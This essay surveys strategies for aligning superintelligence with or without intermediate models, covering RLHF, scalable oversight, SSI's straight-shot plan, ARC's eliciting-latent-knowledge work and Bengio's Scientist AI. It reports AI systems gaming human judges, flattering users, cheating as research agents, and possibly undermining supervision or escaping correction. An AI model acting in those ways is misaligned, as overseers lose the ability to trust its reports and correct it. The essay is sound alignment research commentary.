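# Aligning a superintelligence with no deployed intermediate models to study or to use as overseers

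## What intermediate models are used for, and what it means to have none

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Its hardest case is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar definition in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* In the failure he describes, AI systems would resist correction, mislead their overseers or seize resources without anyone having intended it, on such a scale that they would become the dominant actors on the planet.

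Most published plans for avoiding that outcome are stepwise, with a laboratory building a series of increasingly capable models that each inform or supervise the making of the next. The models before the final one are intermediate models, whether or not anyone releases them. A direct route would release nothing before a superintelligence exists, a plan that Safe Superintelligence Inc. calls a "straight shot". A model is deployed once people outside the group that built it are using it, while use by only the laboratory's own staff is internal use. What a project gives up by taking the direct route depends on how other developers use intermediate models, and much of the need for those models comes from a weakness in how developers train models today.

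### Training from human feedback

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The model gains a lot of knowledge this way but is still poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", an untuned model from Meta gives the name, then continues with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

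Reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, turns such a predictor into an assistant in three steps. Developers first train the model on well-written examples of questions and answers. Next they show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. (People are inconsistent when they hand out numerical marks, which is why, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers ask for comparisons.) A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If people preferred answer y to answer y′ for the prompt x, training adjusts the reward model r to make this quantity small:

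−log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the expression shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a model trained only to raise its score can end up producing nonsense.

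Human judgement enters when people compare answers, and every later step depends on those comparisons. The reward model approximates what people approve of, which itself only approximates what is good. Lambert describes how, when developers optimise too hard for the reward model's score, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recount a case in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into the judges' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, and the judges could not tell the difference.

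A second camera angle would probably have fixed that, but it wouldn't help judges who can see everything and still can't tell whether the work is right. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with as much time as they wanted. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people research GPT-4's answers online, which left them more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. These judges lacked expertise in the subjects, and specialists would presumably have done better. But according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, human supervision stops working when the task is too hard for experts to label reliably or the model is more capable than the experts. A superintelligence would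 meet both conditions almost everywhere. Casper and colleagues also point out that the judges' errors would not be random, because training on approval rewards whatever misleads the judge.

Human judges need help with what they cannot do alone, and the usual candidate to provide it is a weaker AI system that people already have some reason to trust.

### Four jobs

The simplest use of an intermediate model is to study how it misbehaves and try remedies while its mistakes still do little harm. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) points to failures so minor in weaker models that nobody has written a test for them, though they could become dangerous in a more capable successor. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how the company's model Claude worked out remedies for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception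 and flattery. The remedies still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had practised on. This is useful, but that increase in size is a small step compared with the gap between any present model and a superintelligence.

Intermediate models also work as overseers. They grade answers, label training data and watch other models for cheating, partly because they are cheaper than people. Lambert puts one human comparison at a dollar or more and one AI judgement at less than a cent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of AI research agents at work, and it flagged attempts to cheat in 39 of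 them. Such an overseer is useful only to the extent that people have good reason to believe its reports. A trusted model is one that people have judged safe enough to rely on for reports, labels or research, and much of the dispute between the two routes is about how anyone could make that judgement.

An intermediate model that can write code and run experiments can also research better ways to align its successors, and can do so faster than a human team. In the same project, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair misbehaviour in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and it tried more than 50 remedies in 60 hours. Research requires more of a model than the other jobs do, because the model must be capable enough to find something new and honest enough for its findings to be useful.

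The last use of intermediate models requires releasing them. When the public uses a model, people learn what AI can do, institutions begin to adjust, and failures appear that the laboratory did not think to look for. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert quotes its reply to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, which began by calling this "incredibly powerful". Such a fault comes to light quickly because millions of people can run into it within days, but that exposure is also the harm. According to the Singapore report, AI safety incidents now affect millions of users.

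### Three ways of having none

A project can lack intermediate models in three quite different ways, and arguments about the direct route often slide from one to another.

Intermediate models may exist but stay inside the laboratory, which is already normal to a degree. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that laboratories used models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra internally before the public could, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that had not been publicly deployed. A withheld model can therefore still fail, but fewer people can learn from the failure. Laboratories now withhold a model until they release it, whereas a direct project would withhold all its models until it reached superintelligence. Its staff could still study every model they trained, use it to oversee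 the next one and give it research to do, so a promise to release nothing rules out only the fourth job by itself.

Or the models may exist too briefly for anyone to study. This would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI and each generation replaced the last within weeks or days. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says the scariest scenarios are those in which this feedback loop takes hold strongly. In *AI for AI safety*, he describes a second loop, in which AI labour goes into safety and has to outpace or restrain the first. There may be only a narrow range of AI ability in which this can be done well. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* advises handing the alignment of successors to AI systems only slightly above the minimum ability the work requires. A fast enough series of models would pass through that range before anyone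 had checked the models in it.

Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI building the next generation of AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". They also report that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervised and approved the output. A system that designs its own successor with no human involved would be a further step. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic said in a 2026 report that this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. As long as a person must approve the work, the speed of their review limits to some extent how quickly one model can replace another, though Bodkin and colleagues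 warn that a person can approve work without understanding it.

Even if each generation of models is short-lived, a laboratory that saved a copy of each could stop development and study them. It would then be in the same position as a project that has intermediate models but withholds them from deployment. Whether it could stop depends on its competitors and on whether anyone noticed in time that it needed to.

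Stopping does not help if there were never any intermediate models. This would happen if one training run produced a system much like today's and the next produced a superintelligence. Today's models would still exist, but they would be far less capable than the superintelligence, with nothing in between. There is little evidence for a jump of this size. The closest in the Singapore report is its finding that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This finding concerns only one skill, and the number of discoveries can jump even when a skill improves steadily, once the skill becomes good enough to be useful.

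| Job | Models exist but stay inside the laboratory | Models exist too briefly to study | Ability jumps and no models exist in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of study | Survives, for staff and invited outsiders | Lost, unless the developer stops to examine saved copies | Lost |
| Overseer of stronger models | Survives | Doubtful: the overseer can do the work, but nobody has had time to check the overseer | Lost |
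| Researcher | Survives | Doubtful: the research gets done faster than people can check it | Lost |
| Way for society to meet AI and for failures to show | Lost | Lost | Lost |

### Three techniques and one question

Three lines of research try to deal with the failure of human judgement.

Scalable oversight covers methods that let a weaker overseer, human or AI, reliably judge the work of a stronger system. Recchia and colleagues describe the usual setting as one where a trusted but weaker judge uses the abilities of powerful but untrusted models to check their answers, for instance by having two copies argue opposite sides. If each model, once trusted, oversees a somewhat stronger one, the result is a chain of overseers.

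In weak-to-strong supervision, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, knowing that some labels will be wrong, and hope that the strong model does better than the weak one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that in experiments the weak model represents humans and the strong one represents a future system more capable than they are. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model only matches the weak one and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

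In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines one such plan. The plan starts with building AI agents that can do experimental alignment work and ends with people relying on that work to decide whether a far stronger system is safe. Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research because making a superintelligence safe may require an enormous amount of labour in very little time.

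Each of these techniques relies on a person or a weaker system to judge whether a stronger one can be trusted. If all of them need an unbroken chain of trusted intermediate models, from present systems to the last one, then a direct project can't use any of them. The questions are therefore which techniques need such a chain, which of the four jobs creates the need, and what a project without a chain could use instead.

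## The case for going directly to superintelligence

The best-known project on the direct route is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). One of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, had been chief scientist at OpenAI and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), head of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He left in May 2024, six months after taking part in a failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. A month later he started SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. In their announcement, quoted in Fortune (2024), they called SSI "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map".

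### The argument from insulation

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has little on its website besides a short statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, which describes safety and capability as technical problems to solve together. The company plans to raise capability as fast as it can while ensuring that safety "always remains ahead", and it expects its business model to shield safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* describes the same promise as not having to be "stuck in a competitive rat race".

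Sutskever has never listed the trade-offs that this race forces on a company, but two are easy to guess. A developer with paying customers has to choose between testing a model for another month and releasing it before a competitor does. Its best researchers also spend time on features that customers ask for. In theory, a company that sells nothing until it has built superintelligence avoids both problems.

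Sutskever also thinks that having no product leaves more of a company's money for research. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how SSI could compete on the $3 billion it had raised by then. Sutskever answered that his rivals spend much of their larger budgets on running models for customers, and that a product also takes up engineers, salespeople and some of the research staff. He said this leaves them with research budgets much closer to SSI's than the totals suggest. Patel pointed out that by public estimates OpenAI was spending five or six billion dollars a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that OpenAI divides its spending among many lines of work, and that nobody needs the largest computers to show that a new idea is right. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the present wave of AI, with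 two graphics processors. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Sutskever accepted that more computing power helps with building the very best system.

The insulation argument is a good one, but it only supports withholding models from the public. SSI would be just as insulated from the market if it trained a long series of intermediate models for internal use only. A company with no customers can also still face outside pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that SSI was raising money at a valuation of over $30 billion with no revenue, so the company depends on its investors' patience. By August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), observers believed that some of those investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Competitors can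 also hurry a company that sells nothing if its founders think that whoever builds superintelligence first will decide how safe it is.

### Sutskever's "maybe"

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever said "Maybe." He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of the daily competition, but he gave two reasons why the plan might change. The practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time (he guessed 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people), and a company can't easily go that long without a product. He also thought it valuable for the best AI to be out in the world and affecting it.

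Sutskever then argued against his own company's plan. He said that an essay about what AI will do can be interesting, but seeing an AI do those things is "incomparable", so releasing powerful AI is the only way to get across what it is. Patel gave another reason for early release. Aircraft and the Linux operating system, he said, became safe mostly because people used them and fixed what failed. Sutskever didn't dispute this, and answered that even a straight shot to superintelligence would involve gradual release, which he called "an inherent component of any plan". The only open question, he said, was what a company should release first.

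Sutskever's answer makes more sense given what he means by superintelligence, which is a system that starts out knowing very little and learns on the job. He thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" has misled people. It arose as the opposite of narrow AI, such as a chess program that can do nothing else, and it suggests a finished system that can already do every job. Humans don't meet that standard either, because they start out lacking most knowledge and learn as they work. He compared his superintelligence to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old whom an employer could send off to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

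This student is an intermediate model that is very good at learning, not yet a superintelligence by the usual definition. The straight shot that Sutskever described in 2025 would therefore still pass through weaker stages that the public would see, but they would be stages of one system after its release. This changes what a developer can do when something goes wrong. A company that releases a series of fixed models can examine each one before it releases the next, but a system that keeps learning soon differs from the version the company tested in the laboratory.

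Patel saw a further difficulty in that copies of an AI, unlike people, could merge what each had learned. If one copy learned medicine, another law and another chip design, the combined model might become superintelligent without anyone redesigning it. Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, though he thought the size of the world would slow it. He later said he expected companies to specialise, because each would have spent so much training its AI for one field that others would not want to repeat the work. Patel objected that one company with the first such learner could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his intuition was still against it.

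### Generalisation as the root of the problem

The interview also contains a deeper argument for the direct route, although Sutskever never presents it as one. He thinks today's models generalise far worse than people, meaning they are much less reliable at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. The models' resemblance to the first student may explain why they do so well in tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

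Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning, because they reliably learn mathematics and computer code, which their distant ancestors never needed. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so well, since our ancestors needed those abilities for hundreds of millions of years, but it wouldn't explain mathematics or code in the same way. He suspects that part of the explanation is an inner sense of how well things are going, which lets a teenager learn to drive in about ten hours without a teacher scoring each action. Machine learning researchers call this a value function, an estimate during a task of how well it will turn out. Sutskever has ideas about how to build something comparable but would not describe them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

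He suggested that unreliable generalisation also makes alignment hard, and that it could explain why an AI's abilities to learn human values and to act on them are fragile. If he is right, research that made a system a better learner would also make it easier to align, which would explain why SSI treats safety and capability as one problem. The case for studying today's models would also be weaker, because many of their failures would come from a defect that the final system would not have. He expects the current approach to "go some distance and then peter out".

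This is probably the best reason anyone at SSI has given for skipping intermediate models, but nobody has demonstrated that a system that knows what people value would act on that knowledge. A system that generalised perfectly from examples of human values would know what people value in situations that nobody had shown it. It might still not be motivated by those values, just as a skilled con artist can understand his victims very well without caring about them. Better generalisation could help a developer's chosen goal carry over to new situations, but it would do the same for a goal the developer had instilled by mistake. Sutskever said that questions about what much better generalisation would do for alignment are unanswerable for now.

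### What the system should want

Sutskever proposed building an AI that is robustly aligned to care about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. People feel some empathy for animals, which he attributes to the brain modeling others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, because this is efficient. An AI might come to care about other minds in the same way.

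Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, numbering in the trillions, so an AI with this goal might give humans very little weight. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas that companies could use when they needed one. He also admitted that a powerful enough system pursuing even a sensible goal single-mindedly could produce results people would not like. He said that capping the power of the most powerful superintelligence would help a great deal, though he didn't know how to do it.

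According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman have since called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Their limit would rise in steps, so it fits the stepwise route better than the direct one. A fixed cap like the one Sutskever wished for would help a direct project more, because the builders of a less capable final system have less to get right without having seen anything like it.

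By the time of the interview, Sutskever had moved somewhat closer to the stepwise developers' view. He said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. His reason was that even most people who work on AI can't imagine what very powerful AI will be like. He predicted that once people could see it, AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors would work together on it, and governments and the public would want to act. This argument is about how people respond to AI, so it gives a company a reason to show its models but little evidence about whether studying a weak model helps anyone align a strong one.

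### SSI since the interview

On 27 July 2026 SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership. In the joint press release, NVIDIA (2026) said that it had invested in SSI after getting rare access to its closely guarded research, and that its new Vera Rubin computers would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." The release still describes SSI as a straight-shot laboratory with one product. It doesn't give the size of the investment, but according to it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*, Reuters and Bloomberg put it at about $5 billion, citing people familiar with the deal. That brings the total SSI has raised to more than $7 billion. SiliconANGLE noted that SSI had not released any notable model or research paper at the time of the announcement.

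Everything else about SSI's progress in 2026 comes from people outside the company. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, traces where the August rumours began. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast early that month that the company planned to release its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just gained access to what would be the year's most important model release, but he didn't say whose model it was. Later that day the AI commentator Andrew Curran shared rumours, which he called unverified, that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends.

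Globes also cited unnamed experts who claimed that SSI's model changes its own weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, as it reads, whereas today's models hold a new document in a temporary store that they lose when the conversation ends. Earlier attempts to update weights this way made models lose knowledge or safety training, but the experts believed that SSI had solved that problem. The claim fits Sutskever's picture of an eager student, which may be why people found the rumour plausible, but Sutskever did not comment. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that SSI has released a model. That month, FutureSearch forecast a 42% chance that SSI would release nothing public before 2029, higher than the chance of any particular kind of release.

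SSI has published nothing about oversight. Neither its website nor the Nvidia announcement explains who or what would judge the work of a system more capable than its makers, or how the company would measure whether safety was ahead of capability. When Patel asked what set SSI's approach to safety apart, Sutskever answered that the company has "a different technical approach", and added that he expects all developers to eventually arrive at similar alignment strategies. For now, outsiders can assess only the reasons for SSI's plan. That may change, since according to FutureSearch, Sutskever has left open the possibility of releasing work on safety while keeping the company's main research private.

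### Guarantees worked out before training

Another group of researchers has published a great deal of theory and isn't trying to keep a superintelligence secret until it is ready. They want to establish mathematically how a system will behave before anyone trains it at full scale. If they succeeded, a developer could go directly to a superintelligence, because the mathematics would give better grounds for confidence than the good behaviour of earlier models.

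Such a project would still train small models, but to check a theory's predictions rather than to find out what goes wrong, as a stepwise developer does. For example, if a theory gives the probability that a network will produce a certain output, researchers can run a small network millions of times and count how often it does. A formula that holds for networks of many sizes, with a proof of the conditions under which it holds, is a better guide to an untested size than a trend in past results. However, small models may meet some condition that a superintelligence does not. For instance, a small model can't tell that someone is testing it, but a superintelligence probably could.

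### The learning-theoretic agenda

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy set out one programme of this kind in *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018). Its central idea is regret, which is what an agent loses because it has to learn about its environment instead of knowing it from the start:

Regret(π, μ) = V*(μ) − V(π, μ)

Here μ is the environment and π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward under that policy, and V*(μ) is the expected reward of the best possible policy for that environment. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on the difference between the two in every environment of a certain class. If the reward measures what the user really wants, a small bound means that the agent serves the user almost as well as any agent could. The proof would apply to any agent that met its assumptions, weak or strong, so nobody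 would have to study a weak one first.

Ordinary regret bounds fail when some mistakes are permanent. Suppose that one of two buttons destroys the world, the other saves it, and the agent can find out which is which only by pressing one. No learning method does well in both cases. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy let the agent delegate some decisions to an adviser who avoids fatal actions and has at least a small chance of choosing the best one. She proved a regret bound for this arrangement, though only for environments with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. This addresses the button problem, but it brings back the difficulty with human judges, because a superintelligence could face choices whose fatal options no human adviser would recognise.

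The world is also far more complicated than anything an agent can hold in its head, so all of the agent's detailed theories about it will be false. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a theory that describes only part of the world and leaves the rest open. Mathematically, such a theory is a set K of possible environments, and the agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them:

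choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π, μ) over all μ in K

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved a regret bound for a simple case in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and an adversary sets the outcome's probabilities within a range attached to each option. Her proposals for how an agent could infer what its user wants are less developed than these theorems.

Critics of the agenda say that its theorems are about idealised learners, while companies build neural networks that nobody designed to satisfy a theorem. A superintelligence may well arrive before the theory can cover it. Kosoy replies that experiments also need theory, because without it nobody knows which findings about weak systems will hold for strong ones. She hopes either to extend the theory until it explains why deep learning works or to find new algorithms that have guarantees and perform well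 enough to compete. Her reply shows why the theory is worth having, but the theory could still come too late. A direct project could use this work only if it was willing to wait for the theory or built its system from algorithms that the theorems already cover.

### Planning for the worst case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to do without observed predecessors by assuming the worst about the future system. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, founded it in 2021. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes proposing a way to train an AI and then trying to tell a plausible story in which that training produces a dangerous system. If he can, he discards or changes the proposal, even if the story might never come true.

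Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu applied this method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The people would see nothing wrong, but the AI might know the diamond was gone, since it predicts everything that happens in the vault. The aim is to train a part of the AI, the reporter, to tell people what the AI knows. But people can train it only on cases where they know the answer themselves, and in all of those cases a reporter that states what the AI knows does as well as one that states what a person watching the screen would believe. Training may produce either, and their answers differ only when the camera image is wrong.

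"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives, for every training method it considers, a case in which the method could produce the wrong reporter. ARC then offered prizes for better ideas and paid out $274,000 after receiving 197 proposals, but none solved the problem in the worst case.

ARC has since turned to a kind of mathematical explanation that is less strict than a proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu start from mathematicians' habit of treating two things as unrelated until they find a connection. If a disastrous output requires two events inside a network, each with a chance of one in a thousand, researchers first estimate the chance of the output at one in a million, then raise the estimate if they discover that the events have a common cause. With good enough explanations of this kind, a developer could estimate the chance of a disaster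 too rare to turn up in testing. The developer could also notice when a system gives a reassuring answer for a different reason than usual, as when the diamond is on the screen only because someone has covered the camera.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate the chances of outputs so rare that ordinary sampling from small language models would almost never produce them. Two kinds of method did better than sampling. One searches for inputs that cause the rare output, and the other extrapolates from the network's internal activity without needing to find one. The search method did better of the two, which was the less encouraging result for ARC's purposes because a superintelligence might misbehave only in circumstances that no search would find, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

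Many alignment researchers think that ARC sets itself too hard a task, because real training may never produce the worst case and a method that works for every conceivable network may not exist. Christiano replies that trying to break a proposal on paper takes much less time than waiting for the AI systems on which it would fail, and that a method that survived would work on any future system. His reply is strongest for a project that goes directly to superintelligence, because a stepwise developer can at least look for signs that its models are heading towards the worst case, while a direct project would find out only once it had a superintelligence.

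### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, proposes building a different kind of system, a Scientist AI, which explains the world and answers questions about it but has no goals of its own. One part comes up with theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to work out how probable an answer is. The system would treat human writing as evidence to explain, so it would conclude from a text claiming the earth is flat only that somebody wrote those words. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it.

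A Scientist AI could also be used to prevent harm from a more dangerous system. Whenever an AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worked out some of the mathematics in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). It is uncertain which theory of the world is true, and averaging the risk over all of them can hide a danger. Suppose a theory with a 5% chance of being right implies that an action will certainly kill everyone, and all the other theories imply it is harmless. The average risk is 5%. A more cautious method uses the highest risk predicted by any theory that remains plausible, which here is 100%. The paper proves that under certain conditions this highest prediction is, with high probability, at least as great as the true risk.

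The most important of those conditions is that the true theory is among those the guard considers. The guard must also be able to calculate how plausible each theory is. For anything as complicated as the real world, it could only approximate this with a neural network. Bengio and his colleagues expect the approximation to improve as the network gets more computing power, so a more capable guard would be safer. The bound applies to exact calculations, and the paper leaves open how to turn it into a practical safeguard.

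The usual objection to building only AI without goals is that people want AI that does things. Companies will go on building agents, and anyone with a good enough predictor can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then taking that action. Bengio replies that society can have agents as long as a system without goals checks what they do, and that a Scientist AI could help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible before anyone builds one. This is less of a shortcut for a project going directly to superintelligence than it first seems, because the system checking a superintelligence's plans would have to be very capable itself, and the project would have to build it first and have good reason to trust it. The project would then be using an intermediate model as an overseer, though a different kind of system from the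 one it oversees.

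## The case for moving in steps: what the published plans assume

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expect to approach superintelligence through a series of weaker models. They reason that nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong with a far more capable system, so a developer should keep each advance small enough that most of the lessons from the last model still apply. The companies differ on how small each advance must be and on whether anyone outside the laboratory has to use the models.

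### A human-level researcher first

Sutskever helped write one of the best-known stepwise plans, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a year before he founded SSI. He and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, admitted that they had no way to control a superintelligence, because methods such as RLHF depend on people being able to judge the AI's work. They gave themselves four years to find a way, with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

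Leike and Sutskever planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast computing power, and "iteratively align superintelligence". *AISN #14*, a 2023 issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, takes "iteratively" to mean that the first researcher aligns a somewhat more capable system, which aligns a still more capable one, and so on. That word is the only sign that the plan assumes gradual progress. Leike and Sutskever did not say how much more capable each system could be than the one that aligned it.

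The first automated researcher would have no predecessor, so people would have to align it with help from weaker models. Some AI systems would help people evaluate work that was too hard for them to judge alone, while the team studied how models carry over what they learn from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods detected them. Leike and Sutskever thought they could study many of these problems on the models of 2023, and the plan did not require OpenAI to release a model.

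This plan is attractive because people only have to align a system about as capable as themselves, whose work they can still check, though slowly. After that, they depend on the automated researcher's judgement of its successors. According to a footnote, models might become able to detect and undermine supervision during training, which could make even the first step fail.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year plan and after both leaders had left, so the team didn't have time to test the idea. According to OpenAI's *Hello World*, the company still has dedicated alignment and safety teams but treats the research as work shared with many other teams.

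### Release as a way of learning

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, makes a different argument for moving in steps. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive at a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers could then only practice for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. It now expects the first AGI to be one in a series of gradually more useful systems. It concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that releasing models helps because public use reveals new threats and society has time to adapt.

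If AI systems form a gradual series, a developer can learn from each one, but that doesn't mean the public has to be using them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also argued that the post inclines OpenAI to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, then instead of releasing it widely, the company might test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) had already said that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms came to outweigh the benefits. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI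 was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Even under a plan built around release, the public may therefore learn least about the most capable models.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to an unreleased model that could work alone for long periods. The model failed in ways that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But OpenAI learned these lessons from internal use, which a laboratory on the direct route could copy exactly.

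### How large a step can be

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and define its assumption of gradual progress more exactly than the other laboratories do. Under this assumption, which they call approximate continuity, they expect general abilities to grow fairly smoothly and predictably, without large sudden jumps, as computing power, data and research effort increase. If a single step led from the chatbots of 2025 to an AI that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

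The assumption lets them test their methods on each new model and discover mistaken beliefs as abilities improve. It also means their methods only have to work for the next several increases in scale. This is an easier task than ARC's, but only while the assumption holds.

Shah and colleagues accept some surprises, within three limits. A model must not go suddenly from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises must be rare enough that the company can mount an emergency effort for each one. And a sudden improvement must affect only a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still stop it from carrying out a complex plan. They give no overall measure of a tolerable step, but say the most worrying risks could take them by surprise only if accuracy on a task rose from chance to over 90% at once. They argue from the history of technology and from test results that such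 jumps are rare.

All three limits apply to a model's abilities. These abilities could grow smoothly while the model's behaviour changed abruptly, for instance once it became able to escape correction, so a developer who stayed within the limits could still be surprised.

Approximate continuity also puts no limit on speed. Shah and colleagues explain why with a model of research that economists use:

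(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The number β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and λ reflects how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power c, research effort becomes cA, and the equation turns into:

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

If λ is greater than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If the exponent on A is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the tenth would take about 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours. The software would still pass through every level of efficiency on the way, without jumping relative to the research effort behind it.

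Nobody knows whether λ is greater than β in AI research. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for the ratio λ/β in computer chess, which would make doublings slower over time. Estimates for several other fields are mostly above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out experiments, which need computing power as well as ideas, so it may exaggerate how fast AI could improve itself. But it also assumes that nobody builds any more computers, which may make it underestimate that speed.

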